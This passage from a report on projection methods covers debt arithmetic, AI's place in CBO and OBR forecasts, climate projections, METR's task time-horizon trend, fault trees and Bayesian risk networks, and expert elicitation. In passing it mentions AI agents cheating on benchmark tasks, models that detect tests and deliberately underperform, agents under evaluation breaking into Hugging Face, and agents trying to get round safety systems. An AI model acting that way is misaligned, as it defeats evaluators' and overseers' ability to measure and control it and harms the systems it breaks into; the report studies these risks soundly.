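Here d is debt as a share of GDP, r is the interest rate the government pays, g is the growth rate of GDP including inflation, and p is the primary deficit (the deficit before interest) as a share of GDP. Interest increases the debt, growth makes it smaller relative to the economy, and the primary deficit adds new borrowing. If debt is 100% of GDP, r is 4%, g is 3% and p is 2%, after one year debt is 100 × 1.04 / 1.03 + 2, or about 103% of GDP. After 30 years it is 203%.

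| Interest rate (r) | Growth (g) | Primary deficit (p) | Debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3% | 2% | 203% |
| 4% | 4% | 2% | 160% |
| 4.5% | 4% | 2% | 180% |
| 5% | 4% | 2% | 202% |
| 5% | 4% | 1% | 168% |

One more percentage point of growth lowers the final debt by 43 percentage points of GDP, but only if the interest rate doesn't change. If the interest rate rises as much as growth does, nearly all of the gain disappears. There is good reason to expect at least some rise, because a faster-growing economy offers better returns on private investment, so the government has to pay more to borrow. As the last row shows, growth can also help by shrinking the primary deficit, if tax revenue grows with the economy and some spending doesn't. The debt then falls even with higher interest rates.

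The example is close to the real position of the United States. In February 2026, the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) projected that debt would rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 120% in 2036, with a primary deficit of between 2% and 3%. *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (CBO, 2026) gives a two-thirds chance that nominal GDP will grow by an average of between 2.7% and 5.1% a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. With r at 4% and p at 2%, a debt of 100% of GDP would rise in ten years to 135% at the lower growth rate and 109% at the higher one.

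The equation is an accounting identity, so it is true by definition. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a research group at George Mason University, describes CBO's projections as "accounting exercises" with no feedback from debt to the economy. That fairly describes the final calculation, but CBO cites rising federal debt as one reason its projected interest rates are higher than those of the past decade. The OBR's baseline has no such feedback. When the OBR added it in a separate model, the interest rate on British debt had to rise by 2.2 percentage points by the 2070s.

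Forecasters also have to guess the identity's values for r, the interest rate on government debt, and g, the growth rate. In peacetime, the rate on British government debt has been as much as 10 percentage points above growth in the early 1930s and more than 10 points below it in the mid-1970s. The OBR assumes that the gap settles at about half a point, at the top of the range it gives for the long-run average. That may well be right on average over 50 years, but the gap in any particular decade could be quite different.

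On these assumptions, British debt reaches about 300% of GDP in 2075–76. The OBR does not expect this to happen, because a government would almost certainly raise taxes or cut spending first. The projection is useful for estimating how much more the government would have to do if it delayed. To bring debt to 95% of GDP, it could improve its primary balance by 3.8% of GDP in 2031–32 and maintain that improvement. If it waited until 2052–53, it would need an improvement of about 8% of GDP.

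### What budget offices assume about AI

AI enters these models mostly through total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. The OBR uses a standard growth model in which output depends on hours worked, private capital, public capital and total factor productivity. The model doesn't explain why productivity grows, so the OBR's economists choose the growth rate themselves. The model can therefore be used only to work out the consequences of a view about AI that was formed without it.

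Official projections of AI's economic effects are cautious. CBO assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points to annual productivity growth in private business outside farming over the coming decade (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026, *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*). It has not published a figure for later years, although its debt projections run to 2056. It also released its latest long-term outlook as data instead of the usual report (CBO, *Outlook for the Budget and the Economy*), so readers can only guess how much AI affects the 2056 debt projection.

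CBO's boost of 0.1 points is small. Dynan and colleagues calculate that a boost five times as large would raise GDP by about 5% after ten years, so CBO's would raise it by roughly 1%. If nothing else changed, that would lower debt from 120% of GDP to about 119%.

In September 2025 a British MP asked whether the Chancellor would commission the OBR to assess what AI might do to the public finances. The Treasury replied that the OBR chooses its own subjects, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which republishes parliamentary answers. In November 2025 the OBR published a central estimate that AI would add 0.2 percentage points a year to UK productivity growth over the next decade, with alternative estimates ranging from less than 0.1 to 0.8. Its July 2026 report projects that productivity growth will rise from 0.8% to 1.0% a year over ten years, partly because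 of AI and partly because the effect of Brexit fades.

There is a respectable argument for low estimates of AI's effect on growth. Dynan and colleagues cite research showing that output per person has grown at a fairly steady rate for 150 years despite a series of major new technologies, which suggests that AI may sustain that rate instead of raising it. But Douglas Elmendorf, a co-author of the paper and former director of CBO, told Columbia Gorge News that he would now assume a bigger boost than CBO does, though he doubts that anybody can know. CBO's forecast also includes economic developments only up to 3 December 2025, and AI systems have improved a great deal since then.

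Both offices have published cases with faster growth. *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (The Irish Times, 2025) reports a 2025 CBO calculation that an extra 0.5 percentage points of productivity growth a year would leave debt at 113% of GDP in 2055, compared with 156% in its baseline. The column attributes the extra growth to AI, but the effect on debt would be calculated the same way for any cause. In the OBR's case, productivity grows by 1.3% a year, as it did in the decades before the 2008 financial crisis, and debt in 2075–76 is about 180% of GDP instead of 300%. The OBR cites a larger effect from AI as one reason for including this case.

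Most of these large improvements come from an assumption about spending. Dynan and colleagues applied the same extra 0.5 points to CBO's 2026 projections, changing how some spending responds to growth, and found debt 39 points lower after 30 years. Spending that grew more slowly than GDP accounted for 30 of those points. For instance, pensions already being paid rise only with prices, and CBO's methods restrain spending on defence, roads and education for the first decade. Revenue contributed 2 points, and the remaining 7 were the net effect of a larger economy and higher interest on existing debt.

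American governments have kept most of these categories roughly stable as a share of GDP for decades, so much of the gain may never arrive. When the OBR let total spending keep pace with the larger economy, projected debt ended up only slightly below the baseline. The fiscal benefit of AI in these projections therefore depends mainly on governments not spending the extra money, which would be a break from past practice.

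The two offices also treat interest rates differently. CBO expects them to rise by about as much as productivity growth does. Dynan and colleagues estimate that if rates did not rise at all, debt would be a further 12 points lower after 30 years. The OBR's faster-growth case holds interest rates fixed, so it looks better than it would under CBO's assumption. Readers comparing the British and American figures would notice this only if they checked the methods.

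The other major omission from the optimistic projections is the effect on jobs. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) describes a surge that holds US debt at 100.3% of GDP in 2035 if people stay in work. If many leave the labour force and draw benefits of $5,500 a year, debt reaches about 108% of GDP. A Brookings working paper, *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, adds other costs that could offset the gain, including more years of pension payments as people live longer and an arms race in military AI.

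The OBR also estimated how tax revenue would change if AI shifted income from workers to the owners of companies. In its illustration, wages and salaries fall from 40% of GDP to 20% by 2075–76. The state takes an average of 46% of wages but 27% of profits, so moving 20% of GDP from wages to profits costs it 20 × (0.46 − 0.27), or 3.8% of GDP a year. That is as large as the permanent fiscal tightening the OBR says Britain would need from 2031–32 to keep its debt at 95% of GDP.

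The illustration assumes that AI halves the wage share without enlarging the economy, while the faster-growth case enlarges the economy without changing the wage share. Separating these effects makes each easy to see, but an AI system able to replace half of all paid work by value would presumably cause both. The OBR's faster-growth case ends with GDP almost 17% above the baseline. If the government collects 34% of that larger GDP in tax, instead of 38% of baseline GDP, its revenue is about 5% higher than in the baseline. Its budget would still be tighter if pensions, nurses' pay and benefits had risen by 17%.

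None of these official cases covers growth much faster than a rich country has managed before, or an AI accident that does lasting economic damage. Dynan and colleagues go further than the budget offices. In their scenario, annual productivity growth rises by a full percentage point, the number of workers falls by 6%, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital. They sensibly decline to put a probability on this scenario, but a finance ministry still has to decide how much attention to give it.

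### From emissions to warming

Climate scientists follow a chain from emissions to concentrations, from concentrations to trapped heat, and from heat to temperature.

People emit about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Plants, soils and oceans absorb a little over half, and the rest stays in the air. Roughly 8 billion tonnes raises the concentration by one part per million, so the concentration rises by two to three parts per million a year. It was about 280 parts per million before industrialisation and is now above 420.

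The extra gas traps heat that would otherwise escape into space. Each doubling of the concentration adds about the same heating, a little under 4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The planet then warms until it sends as much energy back to space as it receives, which takes centuries because the oceans heat up slowly. The IPCC's sixth assessment estimated that a doubling eventually causes about 3°C of warming, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C. Much of that range arises because models differ in how strongly warming changes the amount of sunlight that clouds reflect.

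For many purposes, forecasters can estimate warming from carbon dioxide emissions alone. Warming is nearly proportional to the total carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted, at about 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. At today's rate, the world will emit another 1,000 billion tonnes in 25 years, which would add about 0.45°C, leaving aside methane and other pollutants.

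A climate projection is uncertain because nobody knows how much people will emit, because models respond differently to the same emissions, and because the climate varies naturally. Scientists can separate these sources of uncertainty by experiment. They measure natural variability by running one model many times with tiny differences in the starting weather, and disagreement between models by running dozens of them with the same emissions. They then change the emissions to measure how much the projection depends on them. The table shows the sixth assessment's results as warming above 1850–1900 levels, with the very likely range in brackets.

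| Emissions | 2021–2040 | 2081–2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 1.5°C (1.2–1.7) | 1.4°C (1.0–1.8) |
| Intermediate | 1.5°C (1.2–1.8) | 2.7°C (2.1–3.5) |
| Very high | 1.6°C (1.3–1.9) | 4.4°C (3.3–5.7) |

Future emissions have little effect on projected temperatures for the next couple of decades, because the carbon dioxide already in the air dominates. The central estimates differ by only 0.1°C across emissions scenarios, while the range around each is 0.5°C or 0.6°C wide. By the end of the century the central estimates are 3°C apart, and human choices are the largest source of uncertainty. The IPCC gives 20-year averages because natural variability, mostly through El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, can shift a single year's temperature by 0.1°C or 0.2°C.

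Scientists choose several emissions pathways and calculate the warming from each, much as the OBR holds tax and spending policy constant and calculates the resulting debt. In both cases, the modellers treat human decisions as assumptions and model only the parts they understand.

### Testing AI against the same conditions

Population, debt and climate share three features that make projection possible. Each involves a stock that is large compared with its yearly inflows and outflows. An accounting identity or a physical law connects this year's stock to next year's. Long records in each field show how much the inputs vary and let modellers test their methods on the past.

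Some of the factors in an AI projection change slowly, but they are mostly outside the technology itself. A large data centre takes a year or more to build and a new power line often takes longer, so forecasters can roughly estimate how much computing power will exist in three years. Workers' skills, school curricula and hospital equipment also change slowly, which limits how fast AI can spread through an economy. The abilities of AI systems can change much faster. A developer can get better results from the same chips by changing the training method, and can then release the new model to hundreds of millions of people within days.

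AI capability does behave like a stock in one respect. Once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall all the copies. A report written today can therefore safely project that in 2040 people will be able to run systems at least as capable as the ones they can download now. This minimum is useful in planning for risks such as fraud or help with cyberattacks. But the projection doesn't provide a maximum, and most of the argument about long-term AI risk is about how capable systems could become.

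Identities exist for AI too. For example, the computing used to train a model equals the number of chips multiplied by the speed at which they actually run and the training time. But this identity only gives a forecaster a quantity of computing. In climate science, physics covers every link from the emission of a gas to a rise in temperature. For AI, researchers have found regular relationships between computing and some measures of performance, but no law connects those measures to the number of people who lose their jobs, or to the chance that an AI agent escapes its developer's control. Climate science has a milder version of this problem, since its estimates of economic damage are much less certain than its estimates of temperature, but temperature gives it a solid quantity to start from.

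Records of AI capabilities are much shorter than those used to project population, public finance and climate. Britain has annual population figures from 1871, and the OBR draws on estimates of productivity going back to 1761. Scientists have thermometer readings from 1850 and ice cores that preserve an 800,000-year record of carbon dioxide. The best-known series on the length of tasks that AI can complete starts with models from 2019. Many other tests last only a year or two before the best systems score close to full marks and researchers have to write a harder one, which breaks the series. No record of past systems can show what happens when AI is far more capable than people.

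AI therefore fails the test where it matters most, on the capabilities of future systems and the harms that depend on them. A 50-year projection of either would look like an Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) debt chart but would not be based on an accounting identity.

The established models are still useful for studying AI's effects on things that meet the conditions. A budget office can put faster growth, a lower wage share and higher unemployment into the debt equation together, and publish the interest rate it assumed. A health ministry can take demographers' projection of the number of 80-year-olds in 2050 and estimate how many carers it would need with and without capable machines. Both exercises require stating assumptions about AI, but not predicting it. However, these models can include a risk only if it changes births, deaths, migration, output, interest rates, taxes, spending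 or emissions, and someone can say by roughly how much. An AI agent breaking into a hospital's computers would barely change any of these, and no one can say roughly how much a loss of control over AI would change them.

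## Extrapolating AI trends and modelling paths to harm

Forecasters use two other methods to make numerical estimates specific to AI. One extrapolates a measured trend in AI capabilities. The other breaks the path from an AI capability to a particular kind of harm into steps and assigns a probability to each.

### How METR measures ability

The trend that forecasters extend most often comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR estimates a system's task time horizon, which is the length of task the system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. The headline figure uses a 50% success rate.

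*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's measure, used 170 tasks. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a computer can score the result. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one programmer needs an hour for a task and another needs four, METR counts the task as two hours long.

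An AI agent then attempts each task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group posts new measurements. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as:

p = 1 / (1 + (T / H)^b)

Here p is the agent's chance of completing a task, T is the time a person needs for it, H is the 50% time horizon (the value of T at which p is one half), and b sets how sharply p falls as tasks get longer. If H is 12 hours and b is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a three-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 48-hour one.

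The result refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as the time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the same tasks several times faster. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean even odds on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

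*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could do tasks of about 30 seconds, and that GPT-4 could do tasks of four minutes in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR (2026) found that this task length, or time horizon, doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Since 2023 it has doubled about every 129 days, a little over four months, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026). Most of the argument about timing is over which doubling time to use.

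The individual measurements are much less certain than the trend. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has few tasks long enough for such a system to fail, and people have timed only 5 of the 31 long ones, so the other lengths are estimates. Agents also cheat, and on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers threw out at least 16% of the runs first scored as successes, Metavert reports. Since May 2026 METR has warned that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable with its current tasks. A later METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported in November that capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

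Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the human timings come from a very small and biased sample of people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in those timings affect the trend. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the slope. It remains untested whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger programmers. If it did, it has understated the length of those tasks relative to the easy ones, and the slope would be wrong.

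### Extending the line

If the horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it is:

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

If the starting horizon, H0, is 2.5 hours, roughly the level of GPT-5 in August 2025, then reaching a working month of 167 hours takes a 67-fold increase, or about six doublings. That would take 42 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, ending in February 2029, or 24 months if it doubles every four, ending in August 2027. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which started from weaker models, gave a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031.

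Opus 4.6 provides an early check on these trends. Six months after GPT-5, the seven-month line gives 4.5 hours and the four-month line gives 7.1, but METR measured 12. The seven-month line is below METR's entire interval and would not have reached 12 hours until December 2026. But one noisy result isn't enough to determine how much faster the true trend is. Starting from 2.5 hours, the interval fits any doubling time from about 1.3 to 5.5 months. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, doesn't take the 12 hours literally either, though she works at METR and thought her January forecasts already looked too low.

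By December 2026 the two lines reach 12 and 40 hours. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated 30 to 40 hours for the strongest available systems, which is near the faster line. However, he converted scores on Anthropic's internal capability index into task lengths, so his estimate is more a second extrapolation than a measurement.

An error in the starting value matters less than the choice of doubling time. If the true horizon in August 2025 was 2.3 times lower, AI systems would reach a horizon of one working month 1.2 doublings later, a delay of five months on the fast trend line and eight on the slow one. The choice of doubling time moves the date by 18 months, and its effect grows the further ahead the forecast goes.

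### What could bend the line

METR compared several curves for models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted far better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It found no slowdown, but this is only limited evidence that the exponential trend will continue, because the first part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential. METR points out that tiny changes in early data greatly change the ceiling of an S-curve fitted to it, so no one can work out the ceiling from past measurements.

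Money is the simplest constraint. If a developer spends $10 billion on a system this year and doubles the budget annually, the budget will reach about $10 trillion in ten years, roughly a third of current annual US GDP. Investors will stop funding this growth well before then unless the revenue is extraordinary. Expanding the supply of chips and electricity also takes years. Good training material gets scarcer as tasks get longer, because a month-long project takes much more effort to set up and grade than a ten-minute exercise.

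Some of the recent acceleration in AI progress may be a one-off gain. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. When reinforcement learning used only a tiny share of the computing power for training, a developer could increase it tenfold without buying many more chips. Once it uses a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total computing power for training.

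Progress could also accelerate if AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. In autumn 2026, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying this, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution probably accounted for most of the acceleration. The blogger thezvi gives the interval for the speedup as about 1.3 to 3 times in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). The researchers saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

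Outsiders can't check the reported acceleration of AI R&D at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks, which long-range forecasters need most. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano also found a competing explanation, that higher spending and other inputs appear to account for much of the acceleration. If they are right, spending has to keep growing to sustain the pace, and the trend is less likely to continue.

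Small changes in the doubling time lead to very large differences over a decade. The table starts from 2.5 hours and a first doubling that takes seven months. Each later doubling is then 10% shorter or longer than the one before, a figure chosen for illustration.

| Each doubling takes | Six doublings (about a working month) | Twelve doublings (about five working years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 33 months | 50 months |
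| The same time | 42 months | 84 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 54 months | 150 months |

The fastest and slowest cases are less than two years apart for a working month, but more than eight years apart for five working years. The top row also becomes absurd if extended far enough, because the intervals shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 70 months. Something has to change before then, but the formula doesn't show what. Forecasters who want a probability for faster progress have to ask people to estimate it.

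### A benchmark is not yet work, or harm

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They don't require coordination with colleagues, few limit the resources an agent can use up, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. METR acknowledges this and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. In June, METR (2026) reported that agents could finish projects that take people days or weeks if progress was easy to verify, but were weaker at strategic judgement.

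OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides figures from real work to compare with the benchmark. In March 2026, the company's agents completed an estimated 23% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and by October they completed 46%. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These rates suggest a 50% horizon of roughly two hours on this work, many months after METR had measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Success also depended heavily on the type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

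Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. Part of this gap comes from how task length is defined. METR times people who are new to a task, and someone who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. Naam's more serious claim is that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents can reliably complete grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. If that continues, forecasters have the wrong doubling time for real work. But the claim rests on only four months of data from one company, and over a slightly longer period the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled.

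Even a perfect measure of ability at work would leave out most of what determines harm. The damage a system with a 167-hour horizon does to a hospital depends on who has access to the system, what they want, whether the hospital has installed its security updates, and whether its defenders are using the same system. A trend in capability can therefore supply only one input to an estimate of harm, which also requires modelling the other factors.

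### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers have modelled paths to harm for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale attempt to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure by breaking it into smaller events.

A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backwards through its causes. For example, an operating theatre loses mains and generator power if the mains fails and the backup generator doesn't start, or if the theatre's own wiring burns out. If the mains has a 10% chance of a serious failure in a year, the generator a 2% chance of not starting, and the wiring a 0.1% chance of burning out, we can estimate the chance of losing power. We multiply the probabilities joined by "and", so the first route has a probability of 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.2%. We then add the probabilities joined by "or", which is approximately right when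 the numbers are small, and get a total of 0.3%.

An event tree starts with an event, such as a mains failure, and follows what could happen next. The generator may fail to start, and the batteries may then run out before the surgeons finish. If the batteries last long enough nine times out of ten, the chance that both backups fail and a patient is harmed is 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.1 a year, or once in 5,000 years. Analysts often use both kinds of tree, one to find the causes of a failure and the other to follow its consequences.

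Multiplying the probabilities of the failures assumes that they are independent. They aren't if a flood both cuts the power and disables the backup generator in the basement. This problem is especially bad with AI, because the same underlying ability helps at every stage of an attack. An attack with four stages, each with a 50% chance of success, works about 6% of the time if the stages are independent, but 50% of the time if one skill decides all four.

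### Two ways to model harm from AI

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares two leading proposals for applying such methods to AI, both developed mainly for cyberattacks. The comparison is even-handed, and people behind each proposal wrote it together.

The scenario-based approach, which Malcolm Murray and others published in 2025, starts by choosing a specific attacker, target and method. The modellers use past records to estimate how often such attacks happen, how often they succeed and what they cost. They then ask experts how much each estimate would change given an AI system's scores on relevant tests. In an invented example, 20 criminal groups each attack hospitals five times a year, 4% of attacks succeed and each successful attack costs £2 million. The expected loss is 20 × 5 × 0.04 × £2 million, or £8 million a year. If AI raises the number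 of groups to 30, the attacks per group to eight and the success rate to 6%, the expected loss rises to £28.8 million a year. Increases of 50% to 60% in three of the estimates therefore more than triple the expected loss.

Experts would give a range for each number. A computer would then draw a value from each range, calculate the loss, and repeat this thousands of times to produce a range of losses. The modellers could also see which step limits the attackers most, and so where a defence would help most.

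The other approach, which Krystal Jackson and others proposed in 2026, uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event's probability depends on the events that point to it. The approach is designed to show whether a risk has crossed a level at which a government has agreed to act, for example by pausing a system's release.

Here is a small one, again with invented numbers. A new AI model has a 30% chance of being able to find unknown flaws in hospital software. If it can, the chance of a major attack on hospitals this year is 50%. Otherwise, it is 10%. There is a 60% chance that hospitals install security updates promptly. If they do, an attack has a 10% chance of causing severe disruption. If they don't, the chance is 50%.

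P(attack) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22

P(disruption, if attacked) = 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26

P(disruption) = 0.22 × 0.26 = 0.057

The network is useful for updating estimates when new evidence arrives. Suppose the developer tests the model for this ability, and the test misses half of the models that have it, perhaps because they detect the test and deliberately underperform. If the test doesn't find the ability, the chance that the model has it falls from 30% to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.7), or about 18%.

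| New information | Chance of severe disruption |
|---|---|
| None | 5.7% |
| The test shows that the model has the ability | 13% |
| The test finds nothing | 4.4% |
| All hospitals install updates promptly | 2.2% |

A government that had agreed to act at 10% would act after the positive test. The clean test barely lowers the risk, and lowers it much less than making hospitals update their software. This comparison is useful even to readers who doubt the exact figures.

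The number of probabilities needed in a Bayesian network grows quickly with the number of causes. An event with two yes-or-no causes needs four probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. Standard networks also can't contain loops. For example, a real attack would frighten hospitals into updating their software, which would make the next attack less likely to work, but modellers can't draw an arrow from the attack back to the updates. They can instead draw a separate copy of the network for every month, but then they have many more numbers to estimate.

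### What the experts could not settle

The comparison by Jackson and colleagues draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. It left a long list of open questions, many of which stem from a shortage of good data.

Test scores show whether an AI system has an ability, but they are a poor guide to how often people will use it or what would happen if they did. Developers also report their tests in different formats, so outsiders struggle to compare them. Databases of software flaws typically don't record whether AI helped to find or exploit them, even when other sources confirm that it did, and estimates of damage vary widely between sources. Measuring what AI adds to an attack also requires knowing how attackers perform without it. That will become harder to measure as more attackers use AI, and researchers may have to run experiments with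 volunteers.

Experts can fill some of the gaps with their own estimates. But few people understand both a field such as biosecurity and how AI systems behave in practice, and even they need some data to start from.

Nobody knows how to show that a finished AI risk model is right, because the catastrophes it describes haven't happened and the model is meant to help prevent them. Insurers, by contrast, can compare a flood model with a century of floods. The participants suggested partial checks. Modellers can vary one input at a time to see whether the answer depends on a guessed number. They can also test a single step, for instance by measuring how much an AI system helps novice hackers and comparing the result with what the risk model assumed. Such checks can expose a bad risk model, but passing them doesn't show that its overall estimate is correct.

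The total may be too low in any case, because modellers have time to work through only a few scenarios and the sum leaves out the risk from all the others. Participants suggested that many current methods therefore produce something closer to a minimum. That is good enough for deciding which of two defences to fund first, but it is dangerous to treat it as evidence that a system is safe, so a report should clearly label it as a minimum.

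There was more agreement about using several models. Two teams might disagree by a factor of ten about yearly damage and still rank three defences in the same order. A minister choosing between defences mostly needs that ranking. If the rankings differ, the teams can at least look for the assumption that caused the difference.

Models also go out of date. Each one contains assumptions about attackers, defenders and AI systems, and the participants wanted someone to keep a list of these with the evidence for each. They didn't agree on how often to update a model, but most thought that a major new AI system or an unfamiliar kind of attack should prompt a revision regardless of schedule. They also worried that the field has too few people and too little money to keep up. This is a severe limitation for a report that covers a long period. Jackson and colleagues doubt that one typical attack can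 represent even a year of risk.

### When nobody can list the failures

A nuclear engineer can list all of a reactor's pumps, valves and pipes and look up how often each kind has failed. A general-purpose AI system has no equivalent list, because its users keep finding new things to do with it and its developers can't fully explain how it reaches a decision. Its failures can also look like successes, as when it confidently gives a false answer. AI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face this summer without any component failing the way a stuck valve does.

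Unlike a nuclear reactor, people who attack computers try to get round safety systems, and some AI agents have tried to as well. A probability estimated from last year's attacks therefore doesn't account for how attackers will respond to this year's defences.

Supporters of adapted methods accept most of this but reply that engineers can search for hazards without a list of past failures. Anna Katariina Wisakanto and others published one such method in 2025. Assessors work through a fixed set of headings covering a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it can access and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forwards from the system to possible harms, and backwards from each harm to what would make it possible. They then place each risk in a broad band and write down the assumptions behind it. Jackson and colleagues, who include Wisakanto, call this approach robust and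 defensible, but they offer no test of whether assessors using it find hazards that others miss.

A better argument for modelling paths to harm is that it is useful even if the probability estimates turn out to be poor. The Reactor Safety Study supports this. Its overall estimates drew criticism, some of it fair, but it had also found that small leaks and operators' mistakes were a bigger danger than the giant pipe breaks that regulators concentrated on. In 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania after a stuck valve let cooling water escape and the operators misread what was happening.

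That argument works for hazards that someone can describe. Fixed headings make assessors less likely to forget a known kind of harm, but they don't help with harms that nobody has imagined, and ten years of AI progress could produce many of those. A long-range report could still include the paths that assessors have found, give probabilities only for the steps where they have evidence, and leave the other steps visibly blank.

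## Asking experts for probabilities

When records and test results don't provide all the probabilities a risk report needs, report writers can ask experts to estimate the missing ones through a structured procedure called expert elicitation. Without some structure, a group's answer mostly reflects the opinion of the first person to speak.

### The procedure

Suppose a health ministry wants to know whether AI is likely to cause serious trouble in hospitals. Nobody could check an answer to that, so the organisers first define a checkable outcome. They might ask experts for the chance that, by the end of 2035, an attack carried out mainly by AI agents closes the emergency departments of ten or more hospitals for at least 24 hours.

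Small details in a forecasting question's wording can decide whether an event counts. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that runs large forecasting studies, asked a panel in May and June 2026 when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. This did not count because the question covered only initial releases, and Anthropic had already released both models.

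The organisers then choose the panel. The hospital question needs people who defend hospital networks, people who test AI agents, and probably a few generalists with a good forecasting record. Before estimating anything, the panellists train on questions with known answers, such as the length of the Danube. For each question, they give a range they are 90% sure contains the answer. Most people's ranges contain the answer far less than 90% of the time, and people usually widen their ranges after seeing their own score.

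Each panellist next writes down an estimate, with reasons, before seeing anybody else's. This stops a junior analyst who thinks 15% from writing 2% because a professor did. The organisers circulate the estimates and reasons, often without names, and the panel discusses them. This resolves some differences immediately, such as when one panellist has assumed that every hospital buys its own records software and another knows that most share a supplier. Everyone then re-estimates in private, so nobody has to back down in front of colleagues. In the Delphi method, panellists do all this anonymously and in writing, over several rounds.

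Finally, the organisers combine the estimates and publish the result with its spread, which should cover both how much the panellists disagree and how unsure each of them is. On the Institute's AI panel, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement and individual uncertainty each accounted for roughly half of the total variation. A chart of only the panellists' best guesses would look about 30% narrower than it should, because the square root of a half is about 0.7.

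### Five estimates, three answers

Suppose five experts end up at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 30%. The median, or middle estimate, is 1%. The mean is 7.3%. A less familiar rule, the geometric mean of odds, converts each probability p into odds, multiplies the odds together and takes the fifth root:

combined odds = (o₁ × o₂ × o₃ × o₄ × o₅)^(1/5), where o = p / (1 − p)

Converted back into a probability, this gives about 1.6%. The table shows how each rule responds when one expert becomes more extreme.

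| Change to the five estimates | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 7.3% | 1.6% |
| The 30% becomes 60% | 1% | 13.3% | 2.0% |
| The 0.1% becomes 0.0001% | 1% | 7.3% | 0.4% |

The median is hard to manipulate because experts can't move it by exaggerating. But it would still be 1% if the two most worried experts both said 90%, and a minister would surely want to know about those two answers.

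The mean of the five panellists' estimates is correct if one of them has the right picture of the world and nobody can tell which. There is then a one-in-five chance that the true figure is 30%, which contributes 6 percentage points to the mean. But this also means that one panellist's high estimate can account for most of the published figure.

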